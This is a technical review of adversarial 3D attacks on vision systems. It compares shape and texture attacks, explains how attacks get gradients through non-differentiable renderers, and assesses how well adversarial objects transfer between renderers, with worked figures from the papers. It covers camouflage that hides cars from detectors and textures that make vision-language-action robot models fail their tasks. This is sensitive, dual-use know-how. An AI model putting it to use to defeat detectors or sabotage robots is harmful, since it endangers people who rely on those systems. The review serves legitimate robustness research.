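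Transferable textures can look less like noise, but they may still be conspicuous. Huang and colleagues measured the visible change with LPIPS, a neural network score that is lower when two images look more alike. Reconstructing the object without an attack gave a score of 0.029, while TT3D gave 0.115 and the direct attack gave 0.191. A larger β lowered TT3D's score to 0.087, but its success rate against some classifiers fell to little more than 30%.

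### Shape alone and shape with texture

Huang and colleagues also report that changing only the shape hardly ever produced the chosen label while keeping the object natural, but they give no figures for this. In their tests, adding shape changes to a texture attack raised the average success rate on the ten unseen classifiers from 61.1% to 65.4% when the attacked model was ResNet-101, and from 44.7% to 51.1% when it was DenseNet-121.

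Adding shape to the attack made every unseen classifier easier to fool, usually by less than eight percentage points. The gain was much larger on DenseNet-121 when the attack was made against ResNet-101: success rose from 73.0% to 89.1%, slightly above the rate on ResNet-101 itself. Without DenseNet-121, the average gain in the first test would be about three points. Success on ResNet-101 fell from 91.6% to 89.0%, so adding shape helped the attack transfer but did not improve it on the known model.

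The failure of shape alone seems to contradict the near-perfect targeted shape attacks by Xiao and colleagues, but the tests differed in several ways:

| | Xiao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | One, known in advance | Random |
| Original surface | A single colour | Colours from photographs |
| Target label | One of six other classes | Random ImageNet label |
| Limit on shape | Smooth movement | Short distances and a smooth surface |

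Attacks succeed less often when they have to work over a wider range of viewpoints. Xiao and colleagues optimised shapes over 15 views and tested them on unseen ones. Targeted success was 79% when the camera's azimuth varied by 15 degrees, but 48% when it varied by 60. Making an attack work from all around an object is harder still.

The effect of a shape attack also depends on the object's original colours. On a plain object, shading supplies almost all the detail inside the outline, so small dents can change much of that detail. A coloured object keeps its original pattern when dented, and that pattern still supports the correct label.

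Lighting may be another cause. TT3D's formula for the image includes shape, colour and viewpoint, but no light sources. If its renderer shows the stored colours without shading, tilting a triangle can't make it lighter or darker. A shape attack would then lose the shading changes that MeshAdv mostly depends on, and could only alter outlines and shift colours around the image. Neither paper varies these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

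The SABER experiments on driving systems compared shape and colour more directly, using the same cylinder for both, and colour accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. Together with the fixed-view results, this suggests that texture is the stronger route when an attack must work under many conditions, but has little advantage under one known set of conditions.

### Do classifiers pay more attention to texture?

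Pestana and colleagues chose to attack texture partly because of an influential experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The experiment used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Classifiers tended to identify the object by its texture, while people tended to identify it by its shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the added textures also contained pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away fine surface detail, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which breaks up local shapes such as the outline of an ear. People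 kept 76% in the shuffled test, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%.

This weakens the argument that texture attacks work because classifiers ignore shape. But it doesn't imply that changing a mesh's shape is more effective than changing its texture. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" to mean fine, repetitive surface detail, while a mesh's texture includes every colour on its surface. An attacker can therefore paint edges, eyes or stripes on a smooth object to create the local shapes that classifiers rely on.

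A classifier labelled one of the silhouettes by Wang and colleagues a golden retriever with 81.5% confidence, although dog breeds often differ in their coats, which a silhouette doesn't show. But those silhouettes didn't have to resemble an existing object. An attacker who alters an existing mesh has much less freedom, because the penalties on moving its vertices keep its outline close to the original.

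### How much evidence there is on shape

The RenderBender survey by Hull and colleagues lists 15 papers on texture and 7 on geometry, and some papers do both. The survey attributes the imbalance to the field's origins in attacks on flat images, so these counts reflect research interest more than effectiveness.

Only three of the seven geometry attacks that the survey describes move the vertices of an ordinary object to mislead an image classifier: MeshAdv, TT3D and the earlier method by Liu, Tao and colleagues. Of the other four, one targets lidar, two target systems that combine several sensors, and one adds rain or snow to mislead models that estimate motion. TT3D gives no figures for shape alone, so the survey's evidence on its effect comes from the other two papers, which both first appeared in 2018.

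## How can an attack use a renderer that gives no gradients?

Game engines such as Unreal Engine and Unity, and film renderers such as RenderMan, take a description of a scene and return only a picture. An attacker can show the picture to a vision model and compute the loss, but the renderer doesn't provide the derivatives needed to work out how the loss depends on the object's vertices or colours. Fischer and Ritschel (2023) explain in *ZeroGrads* that the developers of these programs don't give outsiders access to their inner workings, and that even with access, some steps have no useful derivative because their output jumps from one value to another.

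A renderer is called non-differentiable if its software doesn't provide gradients, even when the image changes smoothly with the scene. In Unreal Engine, as in a real room, a wall gets steadily brighter as its paint gets lighter, but the engine doesn't provide the rate of change. The label can also become outdated. Xiao and colleagues used Mitsuba as a renderer without gradients, but later versions provide them.

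If a renderer gives no gradients, an attacker can estimate them by rendering many slightly different scenes, train a neural network to imitate the renderer, or use the gradient from a matching scene in a differentiable renderer. The remaining option is to optimise the object entirely in another renderer and hope that the attack transfers.

### Measuring the gradient

The attacker can change one value w a little in each direction, render both scenes and compare the losses:

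∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h.

An attack can use finite differences, which estimate a slope by changing a parameter slightly in each direction and comparing the results. In the earlier example of a grey triangle lit from the side, raising a corner by 0.05 gives a brightness of 0.616 and lowering it by 0.05 gives 0.655. The estimated slope is (0.616 − 0.655) / 0.1 = −0.39, close to the exact value of −0.396. The method needs only the loss, so it also works on a vision model that returns scores but gives no access to its internals.

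This method is slow because each step takes two images for every value the attack adjusts. A mesh of 10,000 vertices has 30,000 coordinates, so one step takes 60,000 images. At 100 images a second, that is ten minutes per step, and 1,000 steps would take about a week. The attacker also has to choose h, the size of the change to each value, carefully. If h is too small, rounding to whole grey levels can hide the change in the image, and if it is too large, the estimate no longer describes the slope at the current position.

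To limit computation, Zeng and colleagues adjusted only 14 numbers in Blender, a free 3D graphics program. Five controlled the lighting, and three each controlled the object's rotation, position and colour. They tested the attack on 102 images that the classifiers labelled correctly with high confidence. It fooled AlexNet on 14 images within 500 steps and ResNet-34 on six within 200 steps. Pixel attacks with the same numbers of steps fooled AlexNet on 99 images and ResNet-34 on all 102. In a test with questions about pictures, the Blender attack succeeded on 22 of 100 images and the pixel attack on 66.

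These low rates may have causes other than poor measured gradients. Fourteen numbers give an attacker little control over an image, and the cost function also penalised visible changes. Changing the lighting alone had fooled ResNet-34 on only 14% of images, even with gradients from a differentiable renderer.

The method did much better in *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which left the object unchanged and searched for a position and rotation that would make Inception-v3 give a chosen wrong label. The search adjusted nine numbers, three for the position and a cosine and a sine for each of the three angles. Each step required 18 images, two for each number, rendered with OpenGL, a standard graphics interface. The table compares three ways of searching, and both columns show medians over objects and target labels.

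| Search method | Trials that reached the target label | Highest probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random poses | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The targets were the wrong labels that random search had found most often for each object, so all three methods had fairly easy goals. Alcorn and colleagues warn that the last row is not directly comparable with the others. They also found the differentiable renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy. This may be because turning an object moves its whole outline, where this renderer replaces the true derivative with an invented slope.

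An attacker can also search for a texture without estimating a gradient. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) does this in CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine. Its method, known as ER, enlarges a small mosaic and repeats it across the car. A genetic algorithm, like the one behind the imitation wrinkles, searches for the mosaic that best hides the car from the detector. A mosaic of 16 by 16 squares has only 768 colour values to search, however detailed the car's mesh is.

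### Training a network to imitate the renderer

If a neural network can predict what the renderer would do, the attacker can use the network's gradient instead, because neural networks are differentiable. *CAMOU* (Zhang et al., 2019) applied this idea to hiding vehicles from detectors. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, CAMOU's network takes the camouflage pattern, the vehicle and the background as input and predicts a single detection score.

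*CAMOU* trains a network to predict the detector's score for a pattern, using patterns already rendered and scored, then searches for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. The simulator renders that pattern on the vehicle, the detector scores it, and the result is added to the training data before the two steps repeat. The attacker needs no access to the detector's internals. But because the network imitates the simulator and the detector together, attacking a new detector requires training a new network.

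*DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a network to imitate only the renderer. The network predicts the rendered picture, which then goes to the real detector. The attacker can use the same network against any detector whose gradients are available.

The prediction is feasible because colour has a simple effect on a pixel. To a good approximation,

pixel = m × paint colour + b,

where m is the light falling on the surface and b covers effects such as highlights that don't depend on the paint. Suppose a pixel on a car has a brightness of 0.686 with paint of 0.8, and 0.368 with paint of 0.4. Then m is 0.795 and b is 0.05. As in the earlier shading formula, m is also the gradient for the paint colour.

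The network in DTA works out such values for every pixel from one picture of the car in a plain colour. It produces four maps, and the program subtracts the first from the new colours, adds the second, multiplies by the third and adds the fourth. The part of the network that makes the maps never receives the new colours, so it can't overfit to them. To train and validate the network, Suryanto and colleagues took 30,000 images of a simulated car in CARLA, using 75 locations, eight angles and 50 colours.

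The network's training images show cars in a single colour, so it doesn't learn where a pattern would fall on the bodywork. A separate step repeats a small square pattern, then shifts, scales and rotates it to match the camera's view. This step treats the car as roughly flat, so it can be inaccurate on complex shapes. Suryanto and colleagues vary the placement at random during optimisation to make the attack tolerate these errors.

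They tested the finished patterns in four simulated towns in CARLA itself and compared them with their own re-implementations of CAMOU and ER. The table gives the average precision of two detectors at finding the car.

| Pattern on the car | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 98% | 99% |
| Random colours | 62% | 89% |
| CAMOU | 53% | 81% |
| ER | 46% | 77% |
| DTA | 34% | 76% |

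DTA did best on both detectors, but it beat ER by only one point on YOLOv4. On EfficientDet-D0, random colours alone had more than half as much effect as DTA, perhaps because the detectors' training data included few cars painted like that. A test that compares a camouflaged car only with an ordinary one therefore overstates what the optimisation contributes.

### Better imitations

*ACTIVE* (Suryanto and colleagues, 2023) places the pattern better by using triplanar mapping, which projects it onto the object along three directions and blends the results. Its loss lowers the detector's scores for every class, so that the detector doesn't just give the car another label. The method also uses larger, smoother patterns that look more natural.

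Triplanar mapping still repeats one square over the car. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) instead optimises a texture for the entire vehicle. Neural 3D Mesh Renderer calculates where each part of the texture appears in the image. A network then adds the simulator's light, shadow and fog using two maps, one multiplied with the rendered image and one added to it.

Their extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), fixes a problem with the UV map. The original renderer copied colours from the map into a separate block for each triangle but skipped many points of the map, which received no gradient and kept their random starting colours. The new version goes through the map point by point, so every point affects the image and receives a gradient.

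Modelling the simulator's lighting strengthened the attack far more than reaching every point of the texture. With Neural 3D Mesh Renderer alone, the finished texture left six detectors with an average precision of 20.1%. Adding the network for light and weather lowered this to 9.1%, and the new treatment of the UV map lowered it to 8.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also compared camouflages in CARLA under 16 kinds of weather that their attack had not used. The six detectors averaged 72.9% on the ordinary car, 23.0% with ACTIVE and 8.4% with RAUCA. The paper gives DTA's average as 28.7%, but the six individual figures average 33.4%. The comparison favours RAUCA, because Zhou and colleagues made their texture for the Audi used in the test, whereas DTA's developers had made theirs on a Toyota. RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE was much smaller in photographs of scale models covered with the printed patterns,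 where the detectors averaged 44.8% with RAUCA and 49.7% with ACTIVE.

Training a network to imitate the renderer requires a large number of images in advance, instead of a huge number at each step of the attack. Zhou and colleagues trained their network on 73,728 images, and *CNCA* (2024), a related method for natural-looking camouflage, used 69,120. One pass through a training set of 54,728 images took two hours in the first version of RAUCA and nine minutes in the extended version, which saves and reuses its intermediate renders. The network needs further training for a new vehicle, but starting from one already trained on several objects cut the number of passes to about a fifth.

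The optimisation may also find a pattern that lowers the detector's score on the predicted picture only because of errors in the network's prediction. Such a pattern could then fail in the simulator. DTA's network had a mean squared error of 0.00068 on test images, or a typical error of about seven grey levels out of 255. This average seems to include the blank background, so the error on the car itself would be larger. A success rate on the predicted pictures would therefore mean little without a test in the simulator.

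### Imitating only the loss

Fischer and Ritschel point out that an optimiser needs only the gradient of the loss, not of the whole picture. Their method, ZeroGrads, therefore trains a small network to predict the loss from the scene's settings, as CAMOU does with the detection score. Unlike CAMOU's network, this one needs to be accurate only near the current settings. At each step, ZeroGrads renders a few random variations of those settings, updates the network to fit their losses and follows the network's gradient to new settings.

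Random variation also helps with sudden jumps. In the earlier example, a pixel stayed at 0.2 until a triangle's edge reached its centre. If the program averages the pixel over many small random shifts of the edge, its average brightness rises gradually as the edge approaches, which produces a usable slope.

The number of images per step no longer has to grow with the number of settings. Fischer and Ritschel optimised up to 35,000 linked variables, about as many as a 12,000-vertex mesh has coordinates. But their examples are design and animation problems, such as placing a light or deciding when to turn off an engine. None of the examples attacks a vision model, and Fischer and Ritschel don't claim to outperform renderers with built-in gradients.

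### Borrowing the gradient from a matching scene

UNDREAM, software from Phute, Hull and colleagues, renders the images in Unreal Engine and gets the gradient from Mitsuba. Before the attack, a script reads the position and orientation of the camera and the object in each frame of an Unreal animation. It converts them to Mitsuba's coordinates, which have a different vertical axis, and writes a Mitsuba scene for each frame. The user can check that the scenes match by rendering the object in plain white.

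The attack then repeats a loop:

1. Unreal Engine renders the frames with the current texture on the object.
2. The vision model processes these images, and the program computes the loss and its gradient for each pixel.
3. Mitsuba converts the pixel gradients into a gradient for each point of the texture.
4. The attack updates the texture and puts it back on the object in Unreal Engine.

In symbols, the gradient for the texture T is

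dL/dT ≈ dL/dI (from the Unreal image) · dI/dT (from Mitsuba).

The model always receives images rendered by Unreal Engine, so the attack doesn't have to transfer to another renderer. Only the second factor, the paint's effect on each pixel, is approximate, and it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a shadow multiplies that effect by 0.5 in Unreal Engine but by 0.8 in Mitsuba. If brightening the pixel lowers the loss at a rate of 2, the correct gradient is −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 and the one borrowed from Mitsuba is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Both are negative, so the attacker lightens the paint in either case.

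Errors matter more when one point of the texture appears in several frames. If the same point is in full light in another frame, where both renderers use 0.8 and brightening the pixel raises the loss at a rate of 1.5, that frame adds 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to both totals. The correct total is then −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, but the borrowed total is −1.6 + 1.2 = −0.4, which has the wrong sign and moves the paint in the wrong direction.

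Phute, Hull and colleagues tested UNDREAM by attacking DETR, a widely used object detector, with projected gradient descent (PGD) and Auto-PGD. PGD takes many small steps and keeps the total colour change within a limit, while Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. Both measures were 100% before the attack.

| Largest colour change (out of 255) | Classification accuracy, PGD / Auto-PGD | Detection precision, PGD / Auto-PGD |
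|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.0% / 33.0% | 45.3% / 40.2% |
| 100 | 31.6% / 28.3% | 45.0% / 32.8% |
| 200 | 23.8% / 20.0% | 29.5% / 19.8% |
| 255 | 9.5% / 9.5% | 14.3% / 15.8% |

The paper summarises these results as a fall in accuracy from 100% to 9.5% and in detection from 100% to 6.9%. The accuracy figure matches the table, but the lowest detection figure there is 14.3%. Both summary figures come from an attack with a limit of 255, which is effectively unbounded because any colour can become any other. The smallest limit, 50, is still about a fifth of the full range, and a change that large would usually be visible.

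The experiment also compares attacked objects only with unaltered ones, so it doesn't separate the effect of the optimisation from that of strange colours, which was large in the DTA tests. The attack changed only the parts of the texture that the camera could see, so the object might be recognisable from another side. The results show that the loop works, but give little indication of how strong an inconspicuous attack would be.

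### Two renderers in one picture

Tex3D, the attack on robot control models by Chen and colleagues, combines two renderers differently. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, moves the robot and draws the scene but gives no gradients for an object's colours. At each moment, Tex3D also draws the target object in nvdiffrast and pastes it into MuJoCo's picture:

O = m · F + (1 − m) · B.

F is the object rendered by nvdiffrast, B is the scene rendered by MuJoCo, and the mask m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The robot's model receives the combined picture O, and the gradient passes back through F to the texture. Tex3D then puts the updated texture on the object in MuJoCo. Unlike in UNDREAM, the object's pixels come from the differentiable renderer during optimisation, so the two renderers have to draw the object almost identically.

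Tex3D therefore copies the object's pose, the camera, the lights and the material from MuJoCo at every moment. With unaltered objects, the combined pictures raised the OpenVLA model's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points over ordinary MuJoCo pictures. That rules out large errors, but an adversarial texture could be more sensitive to small differences than an ordinary one.

The full attack made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of its tasks. The failure rate fell to 76.8% without matching the scenes' lighting, and to 65.8% without matching their geometry. Drawing the whole scene in nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6% and took about 25 seconds per step instead of seven.

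The attack also has to work throughout a movement lasting hundreds of frames. Tex3D gives more weight to frames in which the picture changes quickly or the speed of change shifts abruptly, such as when the gripper closes on an object. Weighting all frames equally lowered OpenVLA's failure rate to 82.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. Each task had 50 trials. The table shows the average share of tasks that failed.

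| Model | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| π₀ | 4.6% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| π₀.₅ | 2.8% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

Random noise on the object raised these averages by at most seven points. The last column counts failed tasks, not cases in which the robot did what the attacker wanted. In a separate measurement, Chen and colleagues found that the robot's actions stayed close to the ones the attacker chose, differing on average by 0.018 for OpenVLA and 0.037 for π₀.₅.

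The textures also affected models the attack had not used. Textures made for OpenVLA caused 62% to 71% of tasks to fail on the closely related OpenVLA-OFT, but only 28% to 37% on π₀.₅, which has a different design.

Flat patches were stronger than Tex3D under the original conditions, where a patch caused every task to fail. With a patch, the task failure rate dropped to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object turned. With Tex3D, it stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% across changes in camera angle, rotation and position.

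Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed the original and altered objects and tested them with a Franka Panda robot arm that had one ordinary camera. They ran each task 100 times, varying the objects' positions. The failure rate was about 67% with Tex3D, 41% to 51% with a flat patch, and 50% to 57% with a patch optimised by EOT. Tex3D therefore still caused more failures than the patches, though it was less effective than in the simulator.

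### Optimising on a surrogate renderer

All these methods require some access to the target renderer, or at least to its scenes. An attacker without that access can optimise the object on a surrogate renderer and then use it on the target. This requires no images from the target, but without them the attacker cannot adjust the object if the target renders it differently.

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) attacked software agents that answer questions by exploring simulated rooms. It used a differentiable renderer to alter the rooms' contents, saved them as ordinary 3D model files, and loaded the files into an OpenGL renderer whose settings the attacker didn't know. The attack still worked, but less well than on the original renderer. The paper attributes part of the drop in effectiveness to the saved files, which included JPEG images, because small image changes can weaken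 an adversarial pattern.

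## Does an attack survive a change of renderer when camera and lighting are known?

Altered objects can still mislead vision models after a change of renderer, but less often, even when the attacker can copy the target's camera and lighting into the surrogate renderer. The remaining drop in success comes from differences in how the two renderers turn the same scene into pixels. Three experiments measured this drop, one with altered shapes, one with altered textures and one with both.

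### Why two renderers give different images of the same scene

Differentiable renderers usually simplify how light behaves so that they can compute gradients. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) partly blame this simplification for vehicle camouflage performing poorly outside the simulator. The renderer that MeshAdv uses, for example, treats every surface as matt and leaves out shadows and interreflection. When the target renderer adds these effects, how much the attack weakens depends on whether it tilts the surface or recolours it.

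The grey triangle from the earlier example had a paint value of 0.8, a background light of 0.3 and a lamp of 0.7 shining from the side. Raising one corner by 0.05 darkened the triangle by about five grey levels, and so did lowering the paint value to 0.775. The table shows how much of each change remains in another renderer.

| Where the triangle is | Effect of the raised corner (grey levels) | Effect of the darker paint (grey levels) |
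|---|---|---|
| In the lamp's light | 5 | 5 |
| In shadow | 0 | 2 |
| In the lamp's light, with sRGB colour encoding | 3 | 3 |

The surrogate ignores shadows, so it lights the triangle even if a wing blocks the lamp. In a renderer with shadows, only the background light would reach the triangle. That light is equally strong from every direction, so tilting the triangle doesn't change its brightness, but the darker paint still reflects 3% less light. A shape attack can therefore lose all its effect in shadow, while a texture attack keeps its pattern at lower contrast.

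Interreflection weakens shape attacks in hollows, such as the corner between a wing and the body, because light reflected from nearby surfaces brightens the dark side of a dent. Interreflection affects textures mainly by tinting them, as when a red panel reddens a white panel beside it.

Shiny materials can disturb both kinds of attack. The raised corner tilts the triangle by about 3 degrees, which turns a mirror reflection by 6 degrees, more than ten times the apparent width of the sun. On glossy paint, a small dent can therefore move a highlight that the surrogate did not render. Highlights can also hide a painted pattern. Liu, Yan and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to use brightness to separate the patterned panels of a simulated car from the rest. Under strong light, parts of the bodywork looked about as bright as the doors despite having different values in the texture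 map, so the team had to switch off the lamps to tell them apart.

Renderers also differ in how they handle normals, which affects only attacks through shape. MeshAdv's renderer gives every triangle a single normal, but many renderers blend the normals of neighbouring triangles to make curved surfaces look smooth. Blending blurs ripples that are only a triangle or two wide. Texture filtering also varies between renderers, and it affects only attacks through texture. If neighbouring points of a texture have values of 0.6 and 0.4, one renderer may copy the nearest point and show 0.6, while another averages them and shows 0.5. Averaging can erase fine, noisy patterns, but broad patches survive, and an object of a single colour doesn't change.

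Colour encoding changes every pixel. Renderers calculate with unconverted brightness values, but most image files store brightness on a curve called sRGB, which reserves more of the available steps for dark tones. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues found that Unreal Engine applied this curve automatically on Windows but not on Linux servers without a display. For the example triangle, the curve raises the brightness from 0.636 to 0.819 and shrinks the effect of either attack from five grey levels to three. An attacker who notices the mismatch can correct it by changing a setting.

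Mistakes in moving the object between programs can also look like a failure to transfer. Phute, Hull and colleagues had to convert Unreal Engine's left-handed coordinates to Mitsuba's right-handed ones, and an error there could mirror the object. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues had a similar problem with published camouflages for an Audi. Their model had the same 23,145 triangles as the original but a different UV map, which used the same part of the texture for both sides of the car. Without a conversion, the pattern would have been scrambled.

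### Altered shapes in Mitsuba

Xiao and colleagues took the shapes they had optimised on Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, each for one known view, and rendered them in Mitsuba with the same camera and lighting settings. They then ran the same classifiers on the images. The untargeted success rate was 59.8% on DenseNet and 60.9% on Inception-v3.

In the original renderer, nearly 100% of the targeted attacks succeeded. A mesh that receives the chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success, so the untargeted success rate also started near 100%, and it fell by about 40 percentage points in the new renderer. The targeted success rate fell much further. Xiao and colleagues show the targeted results as a grid of class pairs without an overall rate, and conclude that the targeted attack "barely transfers".

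One likely reason is that MeshAdv looks for the smoothest mesh that still produces the target label, so that label may score only slightly higher than the others. A slight change in shading can then remove the difference. Even then, the classifier may not return the correct label, because the dents have also damaged the features that supported it.

Xiao and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers recognised the unaltered meshes in Mitsuba. They kept only views that both classifiers got right, but they checked this in Neural 3D Mesh Renderer. The classifiers may have been only narrowly right on some of those views, and could get them wrong in another renderer without any attack. In simulator tests by Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, a detector missed the unaltered object in 14 of 100 sampled set-ups, though difficult weather and camera paths caused those failures.

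Let u be the error rate on altered meshes and e the error rate on unaltered ones. If every view that fails without the attack also fails with it, the attack's own success rate on the remaining views is

(u − e) / (1 − e).

With u at 60%, this gives 56% if e is 10%, and 43% if e is 30%.

The results for individual target labels suggest that the alterations caused many of the errors. On Inception-v3, 83.3% of the meshes made to look like a bicycle caused an error in Mitsuba, compared with 32.1% of those made to look like a chair. Each group started from six classes of object, five of them shared. If the classes counted equally, errors on unaltered meshes could explain at most one sixth, or 17 points, of difference between the groups, and the actual difference was 51 points. The low figure for "chair" also suggests that the classifier would have failed on no more than about a third of those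 views without an attack, unless the alterations sometimes helped it.

These figures don't show whether the dents had to be optimised. Some target labels needed rougher changes than others, and a classifier might mislabel an object with a rough surface in any renderer. Testing random dents of the same size in Mitsuba would help settle this.

The paper also doesn't isolate the cause of the loss. Texture filtering can't be the cause because the objects had a single colour, and neither can highlights if Mitsuba used the same matt material. The remaining possible causes are shadows, interreflection, blended normals and colour encoding. Shadows may have mattered less than usual because the lamp was always within 60 degrees of the viewing direction, which would have hidden many of them from the camera.

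### Altered textures in Unity

Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, changed only the textures of ten household and similar objects. They optimised the textures in PyTorch3D, then loaded the objects into SAILenv, a virtual environment built on the Unity game engine. They rendered each object from 60 directions under a single lamp, against a plain black or white background. Their untargeted attack used PGD with three limits on the colour change.

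Their measure is the accuracy lost to the attack divided by the accuracy before it, both in the same renderer, which accounts for errors on unaltered objects. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, the drop is 30/80, or 0.375. The table shows the mean drop over the objects that each classifier recognised before the attack. Inception-v3 recognised all ten in both renderers, while MobileNetV2 recognised nine in PyTorch3D and eight in Unity.

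| Largest change (share of the colour range) | Inception-v3: PyTorch3D | Inception-v3: Unity | MobileNetV2: PyTorch3D | MobileNetV2: Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

When moved from PyTorch3D to Unity, the attack lost more than half its effect on Inception-v3 and over a third on MobileNetV2. Raising the limit on colour changes from 10% to 50% of the full range made almost no difference in Unity. The attack had already succeeded almost completely in PyTorch3D at the lower limit, so the higher limit may not have made the pattern much stronger.

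The attack's effect varied widely between objects. In Unity, Inception-v3's accuracy fell to zero on one object, while another became slightly easier to recognise after the attack. Accuracy on a tennis racket fell by at most 0.07 on Inception-v3 but by between 0.81 and 0.94 on MobileNetV2. With only ten objects, a different selection could have changed the averages considerably.

Shiny materials are a plausible cause of the loss. Unity stores separate maps for a surface's colour and for how metallic and smooth it is, but the PyTorch3D set-up used only the colour map. Meloni and colleagues note that this approximation works best for dull materials under neutral light. They also had to convert the objects between file formats in both directions, which could have introduced further differences.

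They also tried to limit the attack to the parts of the object that matter in Unity. Unity gives no gradients for the texture, but an attacker with a Unity image can still calculate how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's loss. The method scales these values to between 0 and 1 and discards pixels below a threshold. During optimisation in PyTorch3D, only the remaining pixels pass their gradients back to the texture.

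This saliency filter makes the attack less visible, but doesn't make it transfer better. Attacks without the filter usually changed the texture and reduced accuracy the most, and those with the higher threshold usually did so the least. Those with the lower threshold fell in between. The filter also requires images from the target renderer, so an attacker who has never seen the object in Unity can't use it.

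### Textures and shapes in MeshLab and Blender

Huang and colleagues tested TT3D, which changes an object's colours through a neural network and also moves its vertices. They optimised the objects with nvdiffrast, then rendered them in the 3D graphics programs MeshLab and Blender. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label. The last column is an average calculated from their figures for individual classifiers.

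| Attack made on | Renderer | Attacked classifier | Ten other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | nvdiffrast | 89.0% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-101 | MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | nvdiffrast | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | MeshLab | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Blender | 88.8% | 35.3% |

Huang and colleagues' figures show a clear loss when the renderer changes, although they report "no significant performance degradation". Success fell in 43 of the 44 comparisons between nvdiffrast and another renderer. The attack still kept much of its effectiveness: when it had used ResNet-101, almost half the images from a renderer it had not used made a classifier it had not used give the chosen label.

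Leaving out a test of unaltered objects matters less here than in the Mitsuba experiment. A classifier that gets an unaltered object wrong could give any of 999 wrong labels, so it would rarely pick the attacker's target by chance.

The attack on ResNet-101 lost only 5 points on that classifier in Blender, compared with 28 in MeshLab, but its average loss on the other ten classifiers was about 17 points in both programs. The attack on DenseNet-121 followed a similar pattern. The paper doesn't explain this. A closer match between Blender's images and nvdiffrast's would not be enough to explain it, because the attack should then have lost less in Blender on the other classifiers too.

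Huang and colleagues don't explain in the paper or its supplement how they matched the camera and lighting. They report rendering 100 images per object with random parameters, but don't say whether all three programs used the same ones. Their formula for the training images includes no lamps, so if the Blender or MeshLab scenes had any, the lighting changed along with the renderer. The choice of camera probably matters less, because they optimised each object over random viewpoints.

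### Why the three results can't be ranked

| | Xiao and colleagues | Meloni and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack changed | Shape | Texture | Texture and shape |
| Views per object | One known view per attack | 60 around the object | 100 random views |
| What counted as success | Any wrong label | Loss of accuracy | The chosen wrong label |
| Unaltered objects in the new renderer | Not reported | Included in the measure | Not reported |
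| Camera and lighting | Same settings | One set-up described for both | Matching not described |

Both untargeted experiments tested Inception-v3, but their results are hard to compare. Altered shapes misled it in 60.9% of Mitsuba images, while altered textures reduced its accuracy in Unity by at most 0.38 on average. If the classifier also failed on 30% of the unaltered meshes in Mitsuba, the figure for shapes would be 0.44 on the measure used by Meloni and colleagues. Each altered shape also had to mislead the classifier from only one direction. And moving a plain matt object to Mitsuba probably changes its appearance less than adding Unity's shiny materials to a textured one.

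TT3D kept more of its success across renderers than Meloni and colleagues' attack did, even though its goal was harder. But it was also trained on images with random changes in contrast and blur, which resemble the effects of colour encoding and texture filtering. Meloni and colleagues varied only the 3D scene. TT3D's advantage could come from its training conditions, from the broad patterns it produces, or from a smaller difference between the renderers.

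A fair comparison would alter the shape of one copy of an object and the texture of another, then render both from the same views in each renderer and give the images to the same classifier. It would also include an unaltered copy and randomly altered ones.

### Evidence from newer simulators

Tex3D, the attack on robot control models, depends on two renderers producing nearly the same image. Chen and colleagues compared images of altered objects from MuJoCo alone with images from their combined pipeline. The similarity scores were consistently close to 1, the score for identical images. However, they compared robot failure rates between the two setups only for unaltered objects, so it is unknown how much less effective the attack becomes when the renderer changes.

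Tests with deliberately mismatched scenes give an indirect estimate of how much a poor match weakens the attack. For this attack, positioning the object correctly mattered about twice as much as lighting it correctly.

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues moved three published car camouflages into a recent version of Unreal Engine. At noon, from a fixed, raised camera, RAUCA hid the car completely from the detector DETR, while CAMOU and FCA (a texture that covers the whole car) had no effect. These two failures can't be attributed to the change of renderer alone, because the developers had optimised the camouflages against other detectors.

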